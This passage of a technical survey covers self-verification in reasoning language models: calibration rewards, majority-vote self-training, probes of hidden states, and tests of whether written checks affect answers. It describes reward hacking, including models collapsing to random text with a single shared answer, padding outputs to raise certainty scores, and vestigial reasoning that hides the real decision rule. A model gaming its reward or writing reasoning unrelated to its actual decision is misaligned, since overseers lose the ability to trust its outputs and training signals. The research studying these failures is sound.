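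A penalty of this kind is not enough by itself. A model could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0 and pay nothing. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR that adds the penalty to the ordinary reward. With an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

outcome − (q − outcome)²

If a model states the true probability c that its answer is right, its average reward is c − c(1 − c) = c². This rises with c, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

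Not every penalty that favours honesty has this property. The logarithmic score, which is −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong, also has its lowest expected value at q = c. But if an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports q = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

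Calibrated probabilities can still be useless as verdicts. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so t would equal f in the retry model. Under the Brier score, this model still has room to improve. Its average penalty is 0.24, while a model that could tell exactly which answers were right would have a penalty of 0. A reward can encourage the model to learn to make this distinction, but whether it can depends on what it can work out about its answers.

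### Reading a verdict from one token

Written verdicts use up tokens. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs almost no extra tokens because it takes the verdict from the probability that the model gives to a chosen token just after its solution ends.

They begin with the standard objective for training verdicts. The model earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, and pays a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model. Write π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference model's. For a verdict z that is a single token, a known result says that the best possible policy satisfies

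reward(z) = β log [π(z) / π₀(z)] + β log Z

All the probabilities here are conditional on the problem and the solution. Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

Z = Σ π₀(z) · exp(reward(z)/β)

The sum covers every token that could come next. Almost all of them are not verdicts and earn nothing, so each contributes just its reference probability. If the reference model almost never writes a verdict token at that point, Z is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. Yang and colleagues make sure of this by letting an unused special token stand for "this solution is correct". Writing that token would be a correct verdict exactly when the solution is right, so its reward equals the grader's reward for the solution. Therefore

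grader's reward ≈ β log [π(token) / π₀(token)]

In their Qwen models, log π₀ for this token is about −23, whatever the solution. With β = 0.1, the self-assigned score becomes

score = 0.1 × (log π(token) + 23)

A log probability of −23 for the token means "wrong" and one of −13 means "right". Even −13 is a probability of about 2 in a million, so the model almost never writes the token and its text hardly changes. An ordinary token would be a worse choice because, if its log probability under the reference model were −9, Z would be about 3.7 and leaving Z out would shift the score by 0.13.

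Training the verdict then needs no reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues add the squared difference between the score and the grader's reward to the loss. This term has the same form as the Brier score, so the best score would normally be the probability that the solution is right. But they also weight the loss so that right and wrong solutions count equally in each batch, which changes the best score. For example, if three quarters of the solutions in training are right, the best score for a solution with a 75% chance of being right is 0.5. Calibration was still good on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where scores and actual accuracy differed by 0.066 on average.

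The researchers measure how well a model judges solutions by taking the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A model that always accepts or always rejects scores zero, so this measure avoids the weakness in the RISE results. The table gives averages in per cent. The models trained with GRPO alone gave their verdicts in writing.

| Starting model | Solving, GRPO | Solving, LaSeR | Judging, GRPO | Judging, LaSeR |
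|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

As with RISE, the model gets much better at judging answers and slightly better at solving problems. Some of the improvement in solving may depend on a further step, which bases a tenth of the GRPO advantage on the model's own score. Without that step, Qwen2.5-7B learned to judge just as well but solved 41.1% of the problems, slightly fewer than with GRPO alone.

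Yang and colleagues also trained a separate judge, starting from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and using 500,000 solutions written by the LaSeR version of that model. The judge scored 78.9% on the LaSeR model's solutions, compared with 77.6% for the LaSeR model's own scoring. Having written the solutions evidently gave the model no advantage in judging them. On the one problem the researchers plotted, the LaSeR model also gave shorter solutions much higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.83 between length and score). Length is a reasonable clue, since wrong solutions tend to be longer, but a model could exploit it if the score became the main reward.

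### Proofs, where no answer key suffices

All of these methods rely on a final answer that a rule can match, which a proof doesn't have. The statement to be proved is known from the start, so the grader has to judge whether every step holds. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained a language model as the grader for DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025. It had avoided using such a grader for R1-Zero because models learn to exploit them.

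Mathematicians first scored proofs as complete, sound with minor gaps, or fatally flawed. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. If only the score were rewarded, the verifier could earn the reward by correctly failing a flawed proof while inventing errors. To prevent this, DeepSeek-AI added a second check, which it calls meta-verification, of whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward depends on both the accuracy of its predicted score and the result of this check.

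The verifier then grades proofs written by a second model, which must also assess its own proof. Most of the second model's reward comes from the proof's score, and the rest comes from the accuracy of its assessment. If its proof is flawed, it earns more by admitting the flaw than by claiming success. The best way to earn full reward is to find and repair flaws before finishing, which gives the model a reason to verify its own work within the trace.

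As the proofs improve, their remaining errors become harder to find. DeepSeek-AI therefore runs many verifications of the same proof, checks the reported errors, and uses the results as labels to train the verifier further. Because models produce these labels, they are connected less directly to the mathematicians' scores than the labels used at the start. Some connection remains because it is usually easier to check a claimed error in a specific line than a whole proof.

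### Agreement as the reward

A model can also produce a reward without a grader, a mathematician or a separate verifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. The training was otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning.

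Rewarding answers that match the most common one works while the most common answer is usually right. If 14 of the 32 answers agree and are right, and the other 18 are scattered over different mistakes, the average reward is 0.44. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +0.56 and each wrong one gets −0.44, the same as with an answer key. The model learns to consistently give the right answer, which it previously gave less than half the time.

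Suppose the 14 agreeing answers share a mistake and 10 others are right. Those 14 each get an advantage of +0.56, and the 10 right ones get −0.44. Training then makes the right answer less likely, so the wrong one wins the next vote by more. Once all 32 answers agree, every advantage is zero, and training on this question can no longer correct the error.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems without using the answers and tested it on recent competitions. At its peak, the model had roughly double its starting accuracy. When trained on problems from MATH or past AIME competitions, it matched the peak of a model trained with the answers. On the harder DAPO set, it improved about as fast at first as a model trained with the answers, and reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

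After about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, training collapsed. Accuracy on the test problems began to fall sharply, while the self-assigned reward jumped. The outputs had become strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Giving one answer to every question maximizes this reward because the model's answers always agree. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

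In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed Intuitor, which rewards a model for certainty instead of agreement. At each token, Intuitor uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform. The divergence is zero if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few. Its average over the answer replaces the grader's reward in GRPO. On mathematics problems, Intuitor roughly matched GRPO with an answer key, and it transferred better to coding.

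Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. The model in training learned to append a second problem that it had already solved, which raised the average certainty of the text without improving the answer. This exploit did not appear in their runs when the scorer changed along with the model. But a scorer that changes with the model does not always protect it, since the majority vote used by Shafayat and colleagues also changed this way and shifted towards the degenerate answer.

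### False consensus

The majority vote is least reliable on questions where the model is unsure, which are also the questions it could learn most from. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether explicit checks could help there. The researchers took a majority vote over the model's own answers, had the model judge the leading candidates, and compared the answer it chose with the winner of the vote.

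Judging helped mainly when agreement was low, raising the accuracy of the chosen answer by up to about 5 points. It added almost nothing when agreement was moderate, because the judge was about as uncertain as the majority vote, or when agreement was high, because the vote was already reliable.

Li and colleagues also compared training on majority labels with training on true ones. Both used a reward designed to increase the chance that at least one of several answers is right, which should encourage the model to try different approaches. With true labels, answer lengths continued to vary widely, with a standard deviation of 800 to 1,500 tokens. With majority labels, the standard deviation shrank to between 400 and 650 tokens, and the chance that at least one answer was right then declined. The researchers think variety fell because the model was repeatedly rewarded for answers it already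 agreed on and was not reliably rewarded for new approaches.

The remedy depends on how much the model's answers to a question agree. When agreement is high, the majority answer serves as the label for training both the solutions and the verdicts, and correct solutions of unusual length get a small bonus to preserve variety. When agreement is low, the model judges its leading candidates, and if none passes, it learns nothing from that question. When agreement is in between, the method uses the majority vote without judging.

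Across six sets of problems, this raised accuracy by 9.8 points on average over plain majority-vote training, and raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right by 18.7 points. On some of the tests, a version with a second stage of training beat GRPO with true labels by up to 5 points. The extra reward for variety could account for much of that advantage, since GRPO with true labels also tends to narrow a model's answers, and the same reward might improve supervised training too. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than Li and colleagues' description of the result as breaking the ceiling of supervised training.

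The method also still has no external check on correctness. The judge is trained on questions where the model's answers strongly agree, so if a misconception leads most of them to the same wrong answer, the judge learns to accept it. Skipping questions with low agreement doesn't prevent this, because agreement on the wrong answer is high.

### How much optimisation can a self-made verdict withstand?

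The two collapses that Shafayat and colleagues observed came at very different points in training. Each training step used 16 questions. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 questions, when the model had trained on at most about half of the set's 17,398 questions. On MATH, which has 12,000 questions, two full passes take 1,500 steps. Repeated questions therefore can't be the main cause of the collapse on DAPO. A more likely cause is that DAPO's problems are harder, so the majority answer is wrong more often and the model has fewer ways to increase its agreement by answering correctly.

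This suggests that no fixed number of steps is safe. A reward the model generates itself works as long as the model can increase it by being right more often. When the remaining questions are too hard for that, the easiest way to increase the reward is for the model's outputs to agree on something wrong. More training, harder questions and a more thorough search for reward all bring the model closer to that point.

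The reward can't be used to detect a collapse, because it rises as accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. Even a few hundred such answers reintroduce a grader, though only to decide when training should end. Two other signals don't require known answers. On DAPO, the model's distance from its starting point rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues, answer lengths became more uniform before performance dropped. Either signal could reveal a collapse, but both might miss a model that slowly becomes more confident in a few shared misconceptions.

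## Does the checking written in a trace change the answer?

Training can make a model write more checks and judge finished answers better, but neither result shows that a check inside a trace affects the final answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to find the side of an octagon cut from a 10-inch square. It reached 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. Then it wrote "Wait", worked out √2 to eight decimal places and got 4.14 again.

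A check like this can lead the model to find and fix an error, as it would have here if 4.14 had been wrong. It can also confirm the answer, so that the model stops searching, or have no effect, because the model would have stopped at 4.14 anyway. These last two cases look identical in the trace, so researchers have to measure the difference.

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
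| Compare the first complete answer in a trace with the last | Answers that went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong | Errors repaired before the first complete answer |
| Cut the trace at several points and make the model answer | When the right answer becomes available, and whether it gets lost | What the model would have written next |
| Alter a step and let the model continue | Whether the error spreads to the answer | How the model treats errors of its own |
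| Alter a step and make the model answer at once | How much the answer depends on that step | Whether the step decides when the trace ends |

### First answers and final answers

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every line that gave a candidate answer and a program to grade each candidate. They counted the text between two consecutive candidates as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

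These are shares of all reflections, though, and a reflection can only correct a wrong answer. The table averages the published figures over the eight models. "Errors removed" is the rise in accuracy from first to final answer, divided by the fraction of first answers that were wrong.

| Test | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Errors removed (%) | Candidate answers per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
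| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 5 | 3.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 2 | 3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 19 | 4.8 |
| AMC | 88.5 | 89.0 | 5 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 42 | 5.6 |

On MATH-500, about 9 in 100 first answers were wrong, while 100 traces contained about 460 reflections. Even if a model corrected all nine, only about 2% of its reflections would have corrected an answer. So reflection could remove 42% of the errors on that test even though only a tiny share of reflections were corrective. On AIME 2024, reflection removed almost none of the errors.

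Some of the apparent repairs may not be real. Kang and colleagues also stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a small detector flagged a candidate answer. Stopped this way, the model scored 94.4% on MATH-500, although only 92.2% of its first answers had been marked right. Some of the first answers marked wrong were probably unfinished or misread.

The method also leaves out checks made before the first complete answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looks at these local checks. Where one ended in an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Models used 20% of the corrected steps to derive the correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Such corrections would show up in Kang and colleagues' figures as better first answers.

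Reinforcement learning also seems to improve mainly the first answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Fine-tuning on traces that correct a wrong answer didn't help models correct their own. They followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4% to 6% of the time, whether such traces made up none or all of the training set.

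### Changes of mind

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a rarer event, in which a model abandons its strategy partway through a trace. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, and labelled more than a million traces from different stages of training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Only 6.31% of traces contained such a shift.

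More than four fifths of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, so comparing the overall accuracy of traces with a shift (2.6%) and without one (16.4%) is misleading. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Comparing traces for the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 points, and shifts did not become helpful later in training.

Even the 8 points don't show that changing strategy did any harm. Changes will be more common in traces that were already going badly, because a model has more reason to change an approach that is failing. Comparing the same trace just before and just after the change would settle this. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes how to do so by cutting the trace wherever the model writes "Wait", having it answer immediately 100 times, and comparing the success rates at successive cuts.

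d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration themselves, by asking the smallest model again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. There were 50,574 changes from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. As rates, the prompt rescued 23% of the wrong answers and lost 23% of the right ones, and accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At those rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would lose by reconsidering.

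Models also lose right answers without prompting. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls it answer drift when a model commits to the right answer partway through a trace but ends with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use a looser test that doesn't require the model to have written the answer down. They cut each trace after every line, make the model answer, and note the first point at which it is right. They count the reasoning after that point as harmful if the full trace ends in a wrong answer, and as verbose if the answer stays right.

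Most of the models tested reason about images. Stopping R1-VL at the first point where it had the correct answer would have raised its accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, from 80.3% to 88.1%. On MathVision, a harder set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy would have risen by 23.3 points. Qwen3 and another language model showed the same pattern on text-only questions.

Nobody can stop there without the answer key, and these figures probably overstate the damage. If a model switches back and forth between two answers, one of them right, the right one will come up at some cut, and the trace counts as harmful if it ends on the other, even though no check overturned a settled answer. Pure guessing doesn't explain the pattern, though. If it did, the harmful rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right, but it was 11% there and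 24% on questions with free-form answers.

### Altering a step

Counting changes can't show whether a check with an unchanged answer mattered. For that, Zhao and colleagues alter each step and see how the answer responds. They shift its numbers by up to 3, make the model answer at once, and record how much its probability for the original final answer moves. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

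score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model has solved a problem and written a correct check. If the earlier steps are left intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97. If the earlier steps are altered, altering the check as well lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.01 and 0.40, or about 0.2. The first drop tests whether the check is necessary, and the second tests whether it is sufficient to lead the model to the answer. The first test alone would have made this check look useless.

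Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, scoring 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks, including the second calculation of 4.14. Altering Nemotron3-Nano's check of a trigonometric identity changed the probability of its answer by less than one part in 100 billion.

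Zhao and colleagues studied cases in which a model wrote a correct check but used earlier wrong numbers instead and reached a wrong answer. They took the average difference in hidden states between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the hidden states of the check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

A step can also score low because it is redundant. If two steps state the same result, altering either one alone may change nothing, even though the model needs one of them. Removing many steps together is a better test for redundancy. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, so redundancy between pairs of low-scoring steps can't account for much of the result.

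### Are checks more useful on harder problems?

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) also altered steps, but they let the models continue from the altered step. They took traces that had led to right answers, inserted one error and deleted everything after it. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer on GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

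| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, planted errors led to wrong answers more often on harder tests. The kind of error varied between tests, but difficulty mattered even when the kind was the same. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the long arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The 40.9% is probably too high, because human readers found that the program had marked some correct continuations wrong.

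When Gemma did recover from a planted error, it usually seems to have done so without a written check. A language model judge labelled between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as silent, meaning that Gemma carried on with the correct values without comment, depending on how the judge's instructions were worded. The wording that gave 89% produced the labels that best matched those of human readers. A right answer after a planted error is therefore weak evidence of self-verification.

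The third model, the only reasoning model of the three, resisted planted errors best. But Jia and Mu altered the solution it writes after its chain of thought, so its low rates may be partly due to reasoning it had already finished. They kept only 1,603 of its continuations, and its rates don't follow its accuracy on the three tests.

Larger reasoning models also depend more on their traces when problems are hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and made the models choose an answer. On MMLU, both models often chose their eventual answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved with more of the trace.

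Boppana and colleagues also provide the best evidence that written changes of mind reflect real ones. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the answer readable from the model's hidden states shifted a lot. They found inconsistent results on whether these shifts happened at the same moment as the written changes, so a written "Wait" may mark a question the model is unsure about without causing the shift.

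The trace as a whole therefore matters more on harder problems, but the checks that follow a first answer may not. In the traces Kang and colleagues studied, those checks removed 42% of errors on MATH-500 but at most 5% on the two AIME tests. A model that reaches a wrong answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning may be unable to recognize the mistake.

### Why training might keep useless checks

In Wen and colleagues' formula, the expected advantage of checking falls to zero once traces with a check do no better than traces without one. Training then neither encourages nor discourages the check. Text that survives this way is called vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function through evolution.

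The standard illustration is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. A hidden rule rewards it for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, it writes about income and debts, and approves some Canadians by luck. The reward reinforces those decisions along with the text about income that came before them. Eventually the model learns to go straight from nationality to decision. The text about income then contributes nothing, but removing it wouldn't increase the reward. When experimenters trained a model on this task and then made it decide without a chain of thought, most of its decisions stayed the same.

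Checks could become vestigial in the same way. At first the model makes many mistakes, so checking helps and training reinforces it. As its first answers improve, there are fewer mistakes to fix, but the model keeps checking. This would explain why models wrote more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on AIME, even though they made more mistakes on AIME. It would also fit the results of Yu and colleagues, whose tiny transformers learned to check often without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

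The loan example is an easy case, because a model can apply the rule without writing anything down. Nobody expects it to solve a long competition problem that way, so most of a mathematics trace can't be vestigial in this sense. The account also assumes that extra text doesn't lower the reward. A useless check does lower it under a length penalty, and under a token limit whenever the trace runs out of tokens. A limit discourages useless checks more in long traces than in short ones, which could be another reason repeated checks remain mainly on easy problems.

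### What a confirmation is worth

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) labels a check unsuccessful if the conclusion stays the same. One of its examples is "Let me recompute... I still get 70." This is a reasonable way to count repairs, but it doesn't count confirmation as a success. In the retry model, a verdict only determines whether to stop, and most useful verdicts are acceptances.

Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and its check accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The check accepts about 90 of every 100 answers and leaves them unchanged. But it also rejects six of the ten wrong answers, so an accepted answer is right 95.5% of the time. The check's value depends on what the model would have done if the check had rejected the answer, and a trace in which it accepted the answer doesn't show that.

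This is a much better reason for one check than for five. If a second check repeats the mistakes of the first, passing it adds little confidence. Magistral-Small, one of the models Kang and colleagues studied, wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per problem on MATH-500, although 94% of its first answers were already right.

However, when Kang and colleagues cut off all reflection by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy over the five tests fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, though it used 30% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, its wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. In another version, a small classifier read each problem and let the model continue to a third answer if reflection seemed likely to help. Average accuracy was 81.8%, and the model used 24.5% fewer tokens than it did without a cutoff.

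These experiments measure the repairs that stopping early prevents, but they don't test whether a confirmation ends the search. Researchers could test that by changing a verdict in the trace from "correct" to "incorrect" and seeing whether the model continues. Zhao and colleagues' scores can't show this because their method makes the model answer immediately after each step. A check whose only effect was to end the trace would therefore score close to zero and look decorative.

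## Can the chance of success be read from a model's hidden states?

A model can settle on an answer without writing out any verification. If it stops because of an internal estimate that the answer is right, its computation should differ between right and wrong answers even when the text gives no sign of it. Boppana and colleagues used a probe on a model's hidden states to predict which answer it would give. A probe can also test whether hidden states can be used to predict if that answer is right. The idea predates reasoning models. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models can predict, to some extent, whether their own answers are correct.

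### Training and scoring a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for that token, which is a vector of a few thousand numbers. The hidden state depends on the token and everything before it, so at the end of an attempt it can reflect the whole attempt.

To train a probe for correctness, researchers let a model solve many problems, save the hidden state at a chosen point in each trace, and label it 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The simplest probe is linear:

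p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the language model's weights. The researchers then test the probe on new problems.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

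Expected calibration error measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities. It groups answers with similar scores, takes the difference between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If 60 answers score 0.9 and 48 of them are right, the difference for that group is 0.1. If another 40 answers score 0.3 and 12 are right, the difference is 0. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

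A probe can have a good AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving all of a well-calibrated probe's scores doesn't change its AUC, but the scores are then too low. Giving every answer the model's average success rate as its score produces a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance.

### Probing intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed traces at each intermediate answer. They split a trace wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", and had another language model extract the answer from each piece and compare it with the answer key. They merged each piece without an answer into the nearest piece that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece.

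Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of six models on each of four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. Five of the models had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The sixth, QwQ-32B, had learned through reinforcement learning. The probes could be linear or small neural networks, and the selection procedure chose a linear probe in 15 of the 24 cases.

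On new problems from the same dataset, Zhang and colleagues report AUCs above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on AIME. But their tables show an AUC of 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. They also report calibration errors below 0.1, while their tables show an error of 0.14 for the smallest Qwen model on AIME. The AIME figures are rough because each model was tested on 30 problems or fewer.

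The next table gives AUCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on arithmetic word problems was barely better than guessing on logic problems. For the other five models, the AUC on logic problems was between 0.60 and 0.73. Part of the drop occurs because KnowLogic is hard to predict even for a probe trained on it. Transfer from logic to mathematics was better, but the scores were no longer reliable as probabilities, with calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.31. If the models had a single internal signal for a correct answer, the probes should have transferred more evenly.

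Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, at the end of each paragraph, whether the next answer would be right. On MATH, its accuracy peaked at 79% just as R1-Distill-Llama-8B finished the answer. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way there, 10% lower at the halfway point and 5% lower near the end. However, 77% of the answers in the training traces were right, so a probe that always predicted success might have been as accurate. Always predicting success can't raise the AUC, which also increased as the answer approached. The hidden states therefore carried some information about whether the answer would be right before the model finished it, but the accuracy figures don't show how much.

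### Stopping when the probe is confident

If a probe can recognise a right answer, it can also be used to stop the model once it reaches one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, ending each trace at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, or about two problems in 500. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every trace after the same number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe with a threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4% for roughly the same number of tokens.

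Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to make full use of this information. The token savings don't quite establish this, because a probe that recognised only easy problems could also save tokens without assessing the answers. It could stop the model at its first answer on easy problems, where that answer is usually right, and let it continue on the rest. A rule that stops after a fixed number of answers can't adapt in this way. Kang and colleagues' classifier, which used only the problem as input, also saved about a quarter of the tokens, though it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about three points on a different mix of tests. Running the hidden-state probe and a problem-only classifier on the same traces would show how much the hidden state adds.

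### Does training on long reasoning create the signal?

Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes short solutions. This probe performed much worse than the one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens self-verification.

The two models also differ in other ways. Both descend from the same base model, but the distilled one did not start from the instruct version, so the difference could equally come from assistant training weakening the signal or reasoning training strengthening it. Each of the instruct model's short solutions supplied only one answer, so a thousand problems gave its probe at most a thousand training examples, while the distilled model's traces supplied about 6,300. A reasoning model has also often written several checks before its final answer, which gives the probe more information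 to use.

Even a clean comparison would have covered only distillation, since the researchers had no counterpart for the reward-trained QwQ-32B. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation can teach new ones. That paper did not examine correctness signals, but its argument is a reason not to assume that a result for distilled models holds for models trained by reward.

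In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found strong signals of success in ordinary models. They trained linear probes on hidden states at the last token of solutions to 100 MATH-500 problems and tested some of the probes on 200 other problems.

| Model | Trained for long reasoning | Problems solved (%) | AUC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 35 | 0.72 |
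| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 53 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 76 | 0.85 |

The reasoning model is not the best of the five, so long-reasoning training can't be necessary for a strong signal. (Yuan and colleagues say it was trained by reinforcement learning, but it is one of the distilled models.) The differences between the ordinary models are harder to trust. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest AUC in cross-validation, 0.977, yet solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 3-billion-parameter model. Some of its solutions may have counted as wrong because they were cut off or in the wrong format, which a probe can easily detect.

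The signal can also appear in a very small model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch to imitate a program's Countdown searches, including its backtracking. Linear probes predicted whether the final expression would be correct well above chance early in the trace, and with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. Pushing the hidden states in the "correct" direction didn't reliably help the model. The high AUC at the end is unsurprising, since by then the trace shows whether the search has reached its target. The early signal is more interesting, but it may reflect that some sets of numbers are easier than others.

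To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would have to probe both a reasoning model and its starting model on the same problems. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) makes a similar comparison for problem difficulty, using eleven models that include reasoning models and matched baselines. After removing the effect of trace length, the probes scored between 0.16 and 0.33 on the reasoning models and between 0.36 and 0.50 on the baselines for one set of problems. Difficulty was therefore less readable in the reasoning models, but this result does not establish whether the same is true of correctness.

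### Reading the problem instead of the attempt

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A probe that detects only which problem is being attempted gives every attempt at the first a high score and every attempt at the second a low one. There are 100 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. In 81 of them, the right attempt is at the easy problem and the wrong one is at the hard problem, so the probe ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair the wrong way round and ties on the other 18. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

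Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of information:

AUC = λ · AUC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUC between problems

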